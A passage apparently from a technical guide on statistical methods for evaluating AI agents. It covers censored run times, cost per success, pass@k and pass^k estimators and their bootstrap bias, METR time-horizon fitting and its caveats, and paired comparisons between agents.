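The run on the broken machine counts as unsuccessful up to minute 20 and then leaves the calculation. The curve gives a 58% chance of success within an hour and a median time to success of 45 minutes. Dropping the three stopped runs would leave only the three successful runs, with a mean time to success of 28 minutes.

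The area under the curve up to the limit is the restricted mean, the average time without success during the first hour, which here is 42 minutes. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports survival curves and restricted means for agents with a limit of 20 steps. In that study, the event is the agent's first "claim", which ends its participation.

The method assumes that a stopped run had the same prospects as the runs still going. That is reasonable if a machine failed at random, but not if someone stopped the run because it looked hopeless.

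Treating a run as censored is also wrong when the run ends in failure. Suppose that at minute 20 the agent had submitted a wrong answer instead of losing its machine. Censoring the run would still give a 58% chance of success, as if the agent might have gone on to solve the task, although only three of the six runs succeeded within the hour. The solution is to give the failed run an infinite time to success, which keeps it in the denominator. The share of all runs that have succeeded then rises to 17%, 33% and 50% as the three successes occur. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by several governments' AI institutes, uses a similar plot of success rate against a simulated token budget.

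No curve can show whether the last two runs would have succeeded with more time, but researchers can find out by running them for longer. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a budget of five million tokens stopped 21 of 60 runs, so the researchers repeated those 21 without the limit. Some agents improved substantially, but the number of runs that performed clearly worse than the underlying model alone fell only from 48 to 47. Continuing every stopped run can be expensive. Lotan and colleagues instead continue a random selection and weight each result by the inverse of its selection probability, so a run chosen with probability 1/4 counts four times.

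### Successes and failures in separate colours

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven scaffolds and five models on one software task. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, and the median completed run used 81,510. The paper argues that an average across failed and completed runs describes neither, so it calculates the cost of the job from completed runs only and reports the completion rate and the cost of failures separately. Wu and colleagues instead include every run in their token counts because users pay for failures too.

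Both positions are reasonable, and a plot with successes and failures in different colours satisfies both. Suppose the $0.40 and $13.00 runs in the earlier example failed. The successes cost $0.83 on average and the failures $6.70. The cost per success is the total cost divided by the number of successes, $20 / 8 = $2.50. If a user can recognize failures and keeps trying until a run succeeds, the expected number of attempts is 1 divided by the success rate, so this figure also estimates what one success will cost. The cost per success is undefined if no run succeeds.

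Failed runs do not always cost more than passing ones, and an agent that gives up early can look cheap. Workman and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 passed 26% of its one-step runs but 50% of those with six or more steps. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) found that failing attempts at multi-round coding tasks produced 1.1 to 3.1 times as many output tokens as passing ones in the same round, but it warns that the extra work may not have caused the failures, since a difficult situation could cause both.

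The ranking by cost also depends on what counts as success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of its business tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, $0.127, and GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth. When the researchers divided the total cost by the number of tasks solved in all 20 attempts, GPT-6 Astra rose to second and GPT-5.6 Sol fell to third.

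### Plotting cost against success

A joint plot has one point per agent, with cost on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the score on the vertical axis and an error bar in each direction. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, draw such plots for their suite of scientific research tasks. These are some of the results for E2E-Bench, a set of 40 complete research projects, with 95% intervals:

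| Agent | Score | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|
| Smolagents Coder with GPT-5 mini | 22.3% ± 9.6 | $0.076 ± 0.114 |
| Smolagents Coder with GPT-5 | 62.8% ± 9.8 | $0.205 ± 0.025 |
| Asta CodeScientist | 65.3% ± 7.1 | $2.76 ± 0.51 |
| Asta v0 | 70.4% ± 6.3 | $10.64 ± 0.72 |

Asta v0 cost 52 times as much as Smolagents Coder with GPT-5, and the error bars show that it was clearly more expensive. Its 7.6-point lead in score is much less certain. If the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 12 points either way.

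The interval for GPT-5 mini's cost begins at −$0.038, which a logarithmic axis cannot show. With 40 projects and a mean of $0.076, the standard error can be large enough to produce an interval this wide only if a single project accounted for at least 60% of the total cost. Plotting the individual costs would show this immediately.

Success rates close to zero have the same problem. On CORE-Bench-Hard, another part of the suite, Smolagents Coder with GPT-4o scored 5.4% ± 7.4, which corresponds to 2 passes in 37 tasks. The Wilson interval is 1.5% to 17.7%.

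Separate error bars for cost and success don't show how the two are related. To show this, an analyst can resample tasks, compute both summaries from each resample, and plot the results as a cloud of points for each agent. If failed runs cost more than successful ones, the cloud slopes downwards, because resamples with more failures have higher costs and lower scores.

Many joint plots draw a line through the agents on the Pareto frontier. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent does at least as well on both cost and success rate and better on one of them. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier of a typical benchmark, and the most expensive model was on it in only one of nine benchmarks. Luck can put an agent on the frontier. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) has both Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on its frontier. Sonnet succeeded on 38 of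 75 tasks for $136.15, and Opus on 43 for $353.89. That five-task difference could easily be chance, and if the two had tied, Opus would drop off the frontier because it cost more. Redrawing the frontier for each bootstrap resample shows how often each agent lands on it.

Dollar costs also depend on prices and on the prompt cache, which lets a provider charge less for text it has recently processed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job with the same model cost $0.08 through the scaffold pi and $1.86 through Claude Code. The cache supplied at least 97% of pi's input but at most 11% of Claude Code's. Bragg and colleagues include cache discounts and calculate all costs from one fixed price list, so later price changes do not move the points. A caption should give the price list's date and state whether costs include cache discounts.

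## Plots for quantities computed from a set of runs: pass@k, best-of-k and time horizons

Cost per success assumes that a user can retry a failed task. Such a user needs to know what several runs achieve together. Pass@k, pass^k and best-of-k measure this for a given number of runs, so each can be plotted as a curve with k on the horizontal axis. The time horizon combines the runs of many tasks into one number per agent. All four need an interval or band, and the usual resampling methods don't work equally well for all of them.

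### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent attempted a task $m$ times, with $c$ passes and $f$ failures. To estimate pass@k, consider every possible choice of $k$ runs from the $m$ and count the share that includes at least one pass. For pass^k, count the share in which all $k$ runs passed. For a single task, the formulas that Bjarnason and colleagues use come to

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{f}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

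Here $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ items from $a$, which is zero if $b$ is larger than $a$. The pass@k and pass^k of a whole benchmark are averages over its tasks. In the five-task example, the agent passed runs 1 and 3 of task 3 and failed runs 2 and 4. Of the six possible pairs of runs, five include at least one pass (all except runs 2 and 4) and one has two passes (runs 1 and 3), so the task's pass@2 is 5/6 and its pass^2 is 1/6.

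| Task | Passes in four runs | Pass@2 | Pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Mean of the five tasks | | 66.7% | 43.3% |

Both curves start at the mean pass rate, 55%, because pass@1 and pass^1 are the same. The gap between the curves at each k is the share of tasks with mixed results in a set of k runs, which is 23.3% for k = 2.

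The formulas are unbiased if the runs are independent and k is no larger than m. They work even if some tasks have fewer runs than others, as long as every task has at least k runs. This can happen when a server failure removes some runs. The formulas don't apply to retries where the agent can see what went wrong before, since those attempts are not independent.

The average pass rate alone is not enough to calculate these quantities. If all five tasks had a pass rate of 55%, pass@2 would be 80% instead of 66.7%. The error grows with k. In the SWE-bench Verified experiment, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt, while pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. If every task had a pass rate of 34.4%, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 would have been 0.5%. The measured curves stay much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks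 and almost never solves others.

Devstral-2 with nano-agent had narrower gaps. Its pass@1 was 63.5%, its pass@5 76.2% and its pass^5 49.1%. Bjarnason and colleagues take this as a sign of more consistent solutions. The difference in average solve rate can't explain the narrower gaps, since 34.4% and 63.5% are about equally far from 50%, where mixed results are most common. But a strong model doesn't always have narrow gaps. With the R2E-Gym scaffold at temperature 0, Devstral-2's pass@5 was 24.9 points higher than its pass@1, the largest gain of the 12 configurations.

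Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound. When DeepSWE-preview runs five times on each task, it produces at least one correct repair for 52.9% of the tasks, but a developer with a new bug doesn't have the benchmark's tests to identify the correct repair. Pass^k suits situations in which an agent repeats a job unsupervised and every failure matters.

### Bands for the two curves

Resampling the runs within each task and applying the formulas again gives biased results, though it is the natural way to put a band on these curves. A resample draws runs with replacement, so the same failed run can appear twice in a pair and be counted as two separate failures. The table compares the original estimates with the averages over all such resamples of the five-task example.

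| k | Pass@k | Average resampled pass@k | Pass^k | Average resampled pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 63.8% | 43.3% | 46.3% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 69.1% | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 72.4% | 40.0% | 41.3% |

Resampling underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k, and the error for pass@k grows with k. The 95% percentile interval for pass@4 is 60% to 80%, with the estimate at its upper end. No resample can exceed 80% because task 5 has no passing runs to draw.

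More tasks make the problem more visible. With 100 copies of each task, 500 in all, the interval for pass@2 would shrink to about 62% to 65% and exclude the original estimate of 66.7%. The bias remains with ten runs per task. A task with one pass in ten runs has an estimated pass@5 of 50%, but the average after resampling is only 41%.

The task bootstrap avoids this by calculating each task's pass@k once, from the original runs, and then resampling the five resulting values (100%, 100%, 83.3%, 50% and 0%). The average over all resamples is exactly 66.7%. The 95% interval is 30% to 97% for pass@2 and 3% to 83% for pass^2. With only five tasks, even these wide intervals are unreliable.

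For readers who only care about a rerun of the same tasks, an analyst can still resample runs within tasks and then shift the interval by the difference between the estimate and the average resample. In the 500-task case, that gives about 65% to 68%. The shifted interval has the right centre but is still too narrow with four runs per task.

A band around a pass@k curve can make the evidence look stronger than it is. All points on the curve come from the same runs, so if pass@3 is too high by luck, pass@4 probably is too. At the right-hand end, the estimate depends on very few results. For example, Task 4's single pass accounts for 20 of the 80 percentage points of pass@4. Stopping the curve at a k of about half the number of runs avoids the least reliable part. The caption should give both the number of runs and the largest k.

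### The best of k continuous scores

Best-of-k extends pass@k to scores on a continuous scale. With the $n$ scores of a task in increasing order, $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(n)}$, the average best score over all choices of $k$ runs is

$$\text{best-of-}k=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,x_{(i)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the $i$-th lowest score is the highest of the $k$ chosen scores, since the other $k-1$ must come from the $i-1$ scores below it. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to pass@k.

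For the five scores from the bootstrap example (0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.90), the curve looks like this:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-k | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Weight of the highest score | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The highest score always has a weight of $k/n$. With five runs, the estimate at $k = 5$ is therefore the highest score itself, and five runs are too few to tell whether a score of 0.90 occurs in one run out of five or one out of fifty. For this reason, $k$ has to stay well below the number of runs. Limiting the highest score's weight to 10% requires $n = 10k$ runs, or 30 runs for best-of-3.

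With only one task, the analyst has to resample runs, which brings back the bias. For the five scores, the resampled best-of-3 averages 0.58 instead of 0.66. With 30 or more runs, three draws seldom repeat a run, so the bias is small.

### Choosing the best run without the answer key

The formula above selects the run with the highest final score. A user usually can't do that, because the final score comes from hidden tests or from data that don't exist yet. A realistic best-of-k selects a run using only information available at the time, such as the results of visible tests. To compute it, the analyst uses the same formula but sorts the runs by visible score, so $x_{(i)}$ is the final score of the run in position $i$.

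Suppose the run that scored 0.25 ranked first on the visible tests because its solution was overfitted to them, the 0.90 run ranked second, and the other runs kept their order. Best-of-3 would then be 0.45, compared with 0.66 when choosing with hindsight. The average single run scores 0.35, so the gain from three attempts would shrink by about two thirds. Plotting one curve for each selection rule would show how much the score could rise with better selection.

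RE-Bench, an early use of best-of-k, compared agents with human experts on seven open-ended machine learning research problems. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, it aggregated repeated attempts as best-of-k under different time budgets. A budget makes the comparison fairer because eight hours can be spent on one eight-hour run or on the best of sixteen half-hour runs. The horizontal axis of a best-of-k plot should therefore show the total time or cost of all k runs.

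The flight-delay experiment also measured the gain in score from selecting one of three attempts. Each agent could check its work on 100,000 labelled flights, separate from the hidden ones that determined the final score. The simulated selection first rejected any program that broke the data rules, then kept the one with the best result on the labelled flights. The median hidden score was 0.0081 higher than for a single attempt, with a 95% interval of 0.0063 to 0.0098. The estimated chance that at least one of three attempts followed the rules was 99.88% or more.

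That is most of what selection could have achieved. If scores are normally distributed with the typical standard deviation of 0.0107, always choosing the best of three runs raises the median by about 0.0088. The gain achieved is also close to the 0.0091 from replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3. The order of the steps matters because the seven highest scores all came from runs that broke the rules, and a plain best-of-3 would have favoured those runs.

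Selecting from three runs was enough to improve the delivered program, even though comparisons based on three runs often ranked the agents wrongly. Selection only requires comparing individual programs, which 100,000 flights measure precisely, while ranking agents requires estimating the average of a widely scattered distribution. The advantage of selection may shrink over time, since the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original on flights from the following year.

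### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR tests agents on tasks that take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to do the work and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The time horizon refers to these human times, not the time the agent spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

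In a methods note from March 2026, METR models the probability that an agent succeeds at a task of length $t$ as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The parameter $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since $t=h$ gives a probability of one half. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for $t$ gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, it is

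$$h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes. These two numbers imply a slope of about 0.6, so doubling task length reduces the odds of success by about a third. The curve predicts a success rate of 93% on ten-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. A chart with only the 50% horizon doesn't show how much shorter tasks have to be for the agent to succeed reliably.

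METR finds $h$ and $\beta$ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families, and each task has a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap over families, tasks and runs. For each resample, METR recomputes the weights, refits the curve and records the horizon. The middle 95% of these horizons form the interval. METR usually has six to eight runs of each task, and more runs would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite.

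The headline chart pairs well with a plot of the fitted curve that has task length on a logarithmic horizontal axis and one dot per task at its observed success rate. The dots help prevent a common misreading by showing whether a 50% success rate at a given length means that the agent solves each task about half the time or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. METR found that GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

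The bootstrap can also put a band around this curve, containing the middle 95% of the refitted success rates at each task length. Every refitted curve falls from left to right, so the band's edges cross the 50% line exactly at the ends of the interval for the horizon.

### Lopsided intervals and logarithmic axes

METR's December 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On a linear axis, the error bar would extend 3 hours below the estimate and over 15.5 hours above it. On a logarithmic axis, distances represent ratios. The estimate is 2.7 times the lower end and the upper end is 4.2 times the estimate, so the bar is only about 1.5 times as long above the dot as below it.

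A logarithmic axis also suits the model, which depends only on ratios of task lengths, and it shows steady doubling over time as a straight line. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the bootstrap estimates, so the percentile interval has the same endpoints in hours on either axis.

The remaining lopsidedness comes from a shortage of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite contained no task longer than 30 hours. Many shorter tasks constrain the lower end, but some resamples omit most of the long tasks that the agent failed. The refitted curve then declines slowly and reaches 50% only far beyond the longest task, where there are no data.

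METR's David Rein wrote that "the measurement is extremely noisy," as quoted by Understanding AI, and METR later added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. A chart can show this limit by shading the region beyond the longest task and ending any bar that enters it with an arrow. An arrow is also appropriate when some refitted curves never fall to 50% success, as happened when METR tried a flexible curve on data with added noise. Those resamples have no finite horizon, and dropping them would make the interval's upper end too low.

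### Modelling choices that the interval leaves out

METR's bootstrap resamples tasks and runs, but every repetition uses the same type of curve and the same human working times, both of which the March note examines.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. Maximum likelihood penalizes a failure heavily if the curve gave success a probability of 99.9%, so these failures flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

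Fitting other reasonable curves reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting that family's results. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, and it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

A few tasks can also change a time horizon considerably. Without the publicly available tasks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference from the full estimate came from tasks that METR took from RE-Bench. On four of them, the model succeeded in 86% to 100% of its runs, compared with 0% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result shows how much a handful of tasks can influence a horizon. The bootstrap accounts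 for this kind of uncertainty.

It does not account for errors in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If no usable human time exists, a researcher estimates the length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. With errors of this size, the lengths of the longest tasks in a list are probably overestimates, because a task is more likely to be near the top if its length was overestimated. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

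METR estimated the effect by adding extra noise to the task lengths, measuring the change in the horizon and extrapolating back to data without noise. This correction lowered the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts little trust in the exact figure and cannot rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. A cruder correction, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, reduced recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

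All of these alternatives lie within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but most are below the estimate, which suggests a bias that a somewhat wider bar would not show. Plotting each alternative as a small separate mark beside the main estimate would let readers see the direction of the bias.

An independent reanalysis makes that direction less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the intervals widened by only 14%. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because using only the times of successful attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The doubling time of the horizons moved by less than 10% in every version. This is partly because if all human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor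 and the growth rate is unaffected. An error that changes with difficulty, for example because more capable people attempted the harder tasks, could still distort the trend.

### Whether equal ratios mean equal progress

A logarithmic axis makes the step from 3 to 30 minutes look as long as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether these steps are equally hard for agents. They refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all models.

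Task difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose almost steadily elsewhere. So a model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than the logistic one. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they recommend publishing the horizons with a plot of each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, so that readers can see where the relationship bends.

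METR replaced the nearly exhausted suite in November 2026, when it published the results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is well beyond the 16 hours that the old suite could measure reliably. The longer tasks address the main cause of the enormous upper limits, but human times are hardest to obtain for these tasks.

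Results on the open-ended tasks were less favourable. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Other critics doubt that horizons on automatically scored tasks apply to ordinary work at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from models' benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

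METR acknowledges much of this in its published answers to common questions. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A confidence interval from resampling METR's tasks cannot account for this gap, because every resample contains only tasks of the same kind. The axis label should therefore be "length of software tasks with automatic scoring" instead of "length of tasks AI can do".

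## Showing the difference between two agents

A chart of each agent's score and interval is a poor guide to which agent is better. Suppose two agents score 50% and 56%, each with a 95% interval of plus or minus 4 points. The intervals, 46% to 54% and 52% to 60%, overlap, but there may still be good evidence that the agents differ. To judge that evidence, readers need an interval for the difference itself.

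### Why overlap misleads

If the errors in the two scores are independent, their variances add. The interval for the difference therefore extends $\sqrt{4^2+4^2} = 5.7$ points each way. The observed difference is 6 points, so the interval runs from about 0.3 to 11.7 and excludes zero.

Requiring the separate intervals not to overlap is a stricter test, because the gap must exceed 4 + 4 = 8 points. If both intervals extend $h$ points each way, they still overlap when the gap is between $1.41h$ and $2h$, even though the interval for the difference excludes zero. *ActReview* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, avoids strong claims from small differences when the intervals overlap. That policy is cautious, but it would rule out a strong claim from the 6-point difference here.

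Inferring a difference from intervals that don't overlap is safer than inferring no difference from intervals that do. With the usual formulas and the same confidence level, two systems whose intervals don't overlap will also differ in a paired test, because the half-width for the difference never exceeds the sum of the two separate half-widths. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that a paired test can fail to separate such systems, which a correction for multiple comparisons could explain. When gaps are very large, separate intervals are enough. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests agents on proving software correct, neighbouring models are 13 to 33 points apart and no interval extends more than 4.5 points each way.

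When two agents' scores are closer, the difference needs its own plot, with a dot for the estimate, a bar for its interval and a line at zero. *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the numbers for such a plot. On its tool-use score for Earth-science tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Qwen3.5-35B by 0.193, with an interval of 0.172 to 0.214.

### What pairing gains

The calculation above assumed independent errors, but agents usually attempt the same tasks. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall and the difference between them changes less. With $\rho$ as the correlation between the agents' scores across tasks, the standard error of the difference is

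$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2}.$$

When the two standard errors are equal, the standard error of the difference simplifies to $\mathrm{SE}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. A correlation of 0.5 makes the square root 1, so the interval for the difference shrinks from ±5.7 to ±4 points and runs from 2 to 10. This halves the variance, which would otherwise take twice as many tasks.

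Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends publishing the correlation next to each difference. In one worked example, Miller writes that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third, but the paper's formula gives a half. Detecting a 3-point difference in that example therefore takes about 730 questions, not 969.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which is what the formula gives at 0.5. In *UserSWE* (2026), where eleven coding agents work with simulated users on 72 tasks, the average score has a standard deviation of 0.283 between tasks but only 0.073 between agents. Without pairing, variation in task difficulty could easily hide the differences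 between agents.

The correlation also varies between pairs of agents. Two versions of one model tend to fail the same tasks, while unrelated agents may fail different ones. Wang points out that a single error bar per agent therefore cannot work for every comparison on a leaderboard.

### The paired task bootstrap

Suppose E is the agent from the five-task example and F is another agent that attempts the same tasks four times each.

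| | Agent E | Agent F | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Task 2 | 100% | 75% | −25 |
| Task 3 | 50% | 100% | +50 |
| Task 4 | 25% | 75% | +50 |
| Task 5 | 0% | 25% | +25 |
| Mean | 55% | 75% | +20 |

The paired task bootstrap works as follows:

1. Average each agent's runs on each task.
2. Subtract one agent's average from the other's, which leaves one difference per task.
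3. Draw as many tasks as there are in the benchmark, with replacement, and average their differences.
4. Repeat step 3 about 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

For a median or interquartile mean, the analyst instead computes the summary for each agent from the same resampled tasks and then subtracts one from the other. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) uses this approach, with the same draw of test items for every method. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) resamples in pairs where the tasks match and separately where they do not.

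The bootstrap interval for the difference between agents E and F is −5 to 45 points. This is too narrow, as bootstrap intervals usually are with five tasks, and the $t$ interval is roughly −20 to 60 points. Pairing still helps considerably, reducing the standard error from 24.2 to 14.6 points.

Pairing has no such effect when the same tasks are rerun. In that case, applying the stratified bootstrap to each agent separately and correcting for the small number of runs gives a standard error of 11.5 points. Running the agents side by side on the same machines is still worthwhile, because a slow server then affects both.

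### Plotting the difference for each task

A useful figure plots each task's difference as a dot, sorted from lowest to highest, with the mean difference and its interval in a separate row underneath. For agents E and F, it would show that F did better on three tasks and worse on one. A mean of 20 points could also come from a gain of 100 points on one task and none on the others, which would need a different explanation. With four runs per task, a single run can account for a 25-point difference, so individual dots are weak evidence.

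If each agent attempts each task once and the results are passes and failures, every difference is −1, 0 or 1. A bar with four segments then shows the data better: tasks that both agents passed, tasks that only one or only the other passed, and tasks that neither passed. The two middle segments determine the result. If $b$ tasks were passed only by one agent and $c$ only by the other, out of $N$, the difference and its standard error are

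$$\frac{b-c}{N} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

For example, *LEAF* (2026), which tests whether agents that control robots can fix their own failures, compared two scaffolds on 120 task instances. The first solved 108 and the second solved 101. The first solved eight instances that the second didn't, and the second solved one that the first didn't. The formula gives an interval of 1.0 to 10.6 percentage points for the difference, whereas ignoring the pairing gives −2.6 to 14.3. McNemar's exact test, which treats each of the nine instances that only one scaffold solved as a fair coin toss, gives p = 0.039.

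These calculations treat all 120 instances as independent, although they come from 40 tasks with three versions each. If several of the eight wins came from one task, the evidence would be weaker. *LEAF* keeps the versions of a task together when it compares models, and the scaffold comparison needs to do the same.

### Repeated runs help comparisons more than single scores

Extra runs do little to narrow the interval for one agent's score over similar tasks, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Pairing removes much of that part and leaves the luck of individual runs. With $N$ tasks and $K$ runs per agent, and the same average run-to-run variance $\sigma_W^2$ for both agents, the variance of the difference is

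$$\frac{\sigma_D^2+2\sigma_W^2/K}{N},$$

where $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance between tasks of the true difference. If both agents find the same tasks hard, $\sigma_D^2$ is small. For agent E's own score, run-to-run variation accounts for about 15% of the variance with four runs. For the difference between E and F, it accounts for 63%.

Wang found that luck in the answers usually outweighs variation between questions in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, these are the smallest differences that would be significant at the 5% level for typical pairs of models that solve about half the problems:

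| | One answer per problem | Many answers, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training methods that started from the same model. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging the results over five consecutive stages of training raised it to 3.5.

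### The probability of improvement

Agarwal and colleagues suggest another way to compare agents. Their probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one agent beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen task. If $x$ and $y$ are the agents' scores and ties count as half a win, the estimate over $M$ tasks with $K$ runs each is

$$P(X>Y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\mathbb{1}[x_{m,i}>y_{m,j}]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[x_{m,i}=y_{m,j}]\right).$$

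A 50% probability that one agent beats the other means that neither has the advantage. A plot can have one row per pair of agents, each showing a bootstrap interval, with a line at 50%. Agarwal and colleagues drew such a plot for algorithms whose inventors had claimed improvements on the Procgen video games. Several of these algorithms had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the method they were supposed to improve on, and one, UCB-DrAC, had a 40% to 50% chance.

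For pass/fail tasks, the formula reduces to 50% plus half the difference in pass rates, so Agent F's 20-point lead becomes 60%, which adds no information. The measure is more useful for continuous scores, especially when the tasks have no natural common scale.

The probability of improvement ignores the size of the improvement. An agent that is 1% better in every run and one that is 100% better both get a probability of 100%. An agent can even win most runs and still do worse on average. Huai and colleagues report a closely related measure, how often agents improved on the starting settings of a machine learning experiment. Gemma2-2B did so 55.6% of the time, but its mean score was −0.001, slightly worse than leaving the settings alone. Llama-3.1-8B improved on them only 44.4% of the time but had a mean of +0.030. A figure should therefore show the probability of improvement next to the mean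 difference.

### A clear gain that single runs often miss

In the flight-delay experiment, the larger GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher on average than GLM-5.3 Flash but scored lower in 28% of single-run comparisons. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka planned this test in advance and used 144 rule-abiding runs with the larger model and 150 with the smaller one. The average difference is 7.1 standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

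The 28% is consistent with this, because the gain is only 0.87 times the standard deviation between runs. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, so in a normal distribution the larger model would win with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.87}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 73\%.$$

More runs would increase the number of standard errors without limit but would not change the 28%. A figure can show both by plotting the two models' individual runs in one panel and the mean gain with its interval in another.

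The average also conceals differences between scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Gain from the larger model | 95% interval | Single-run comparisons the larger model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.0152 | 0.0110 to 0.0193 | 15% |
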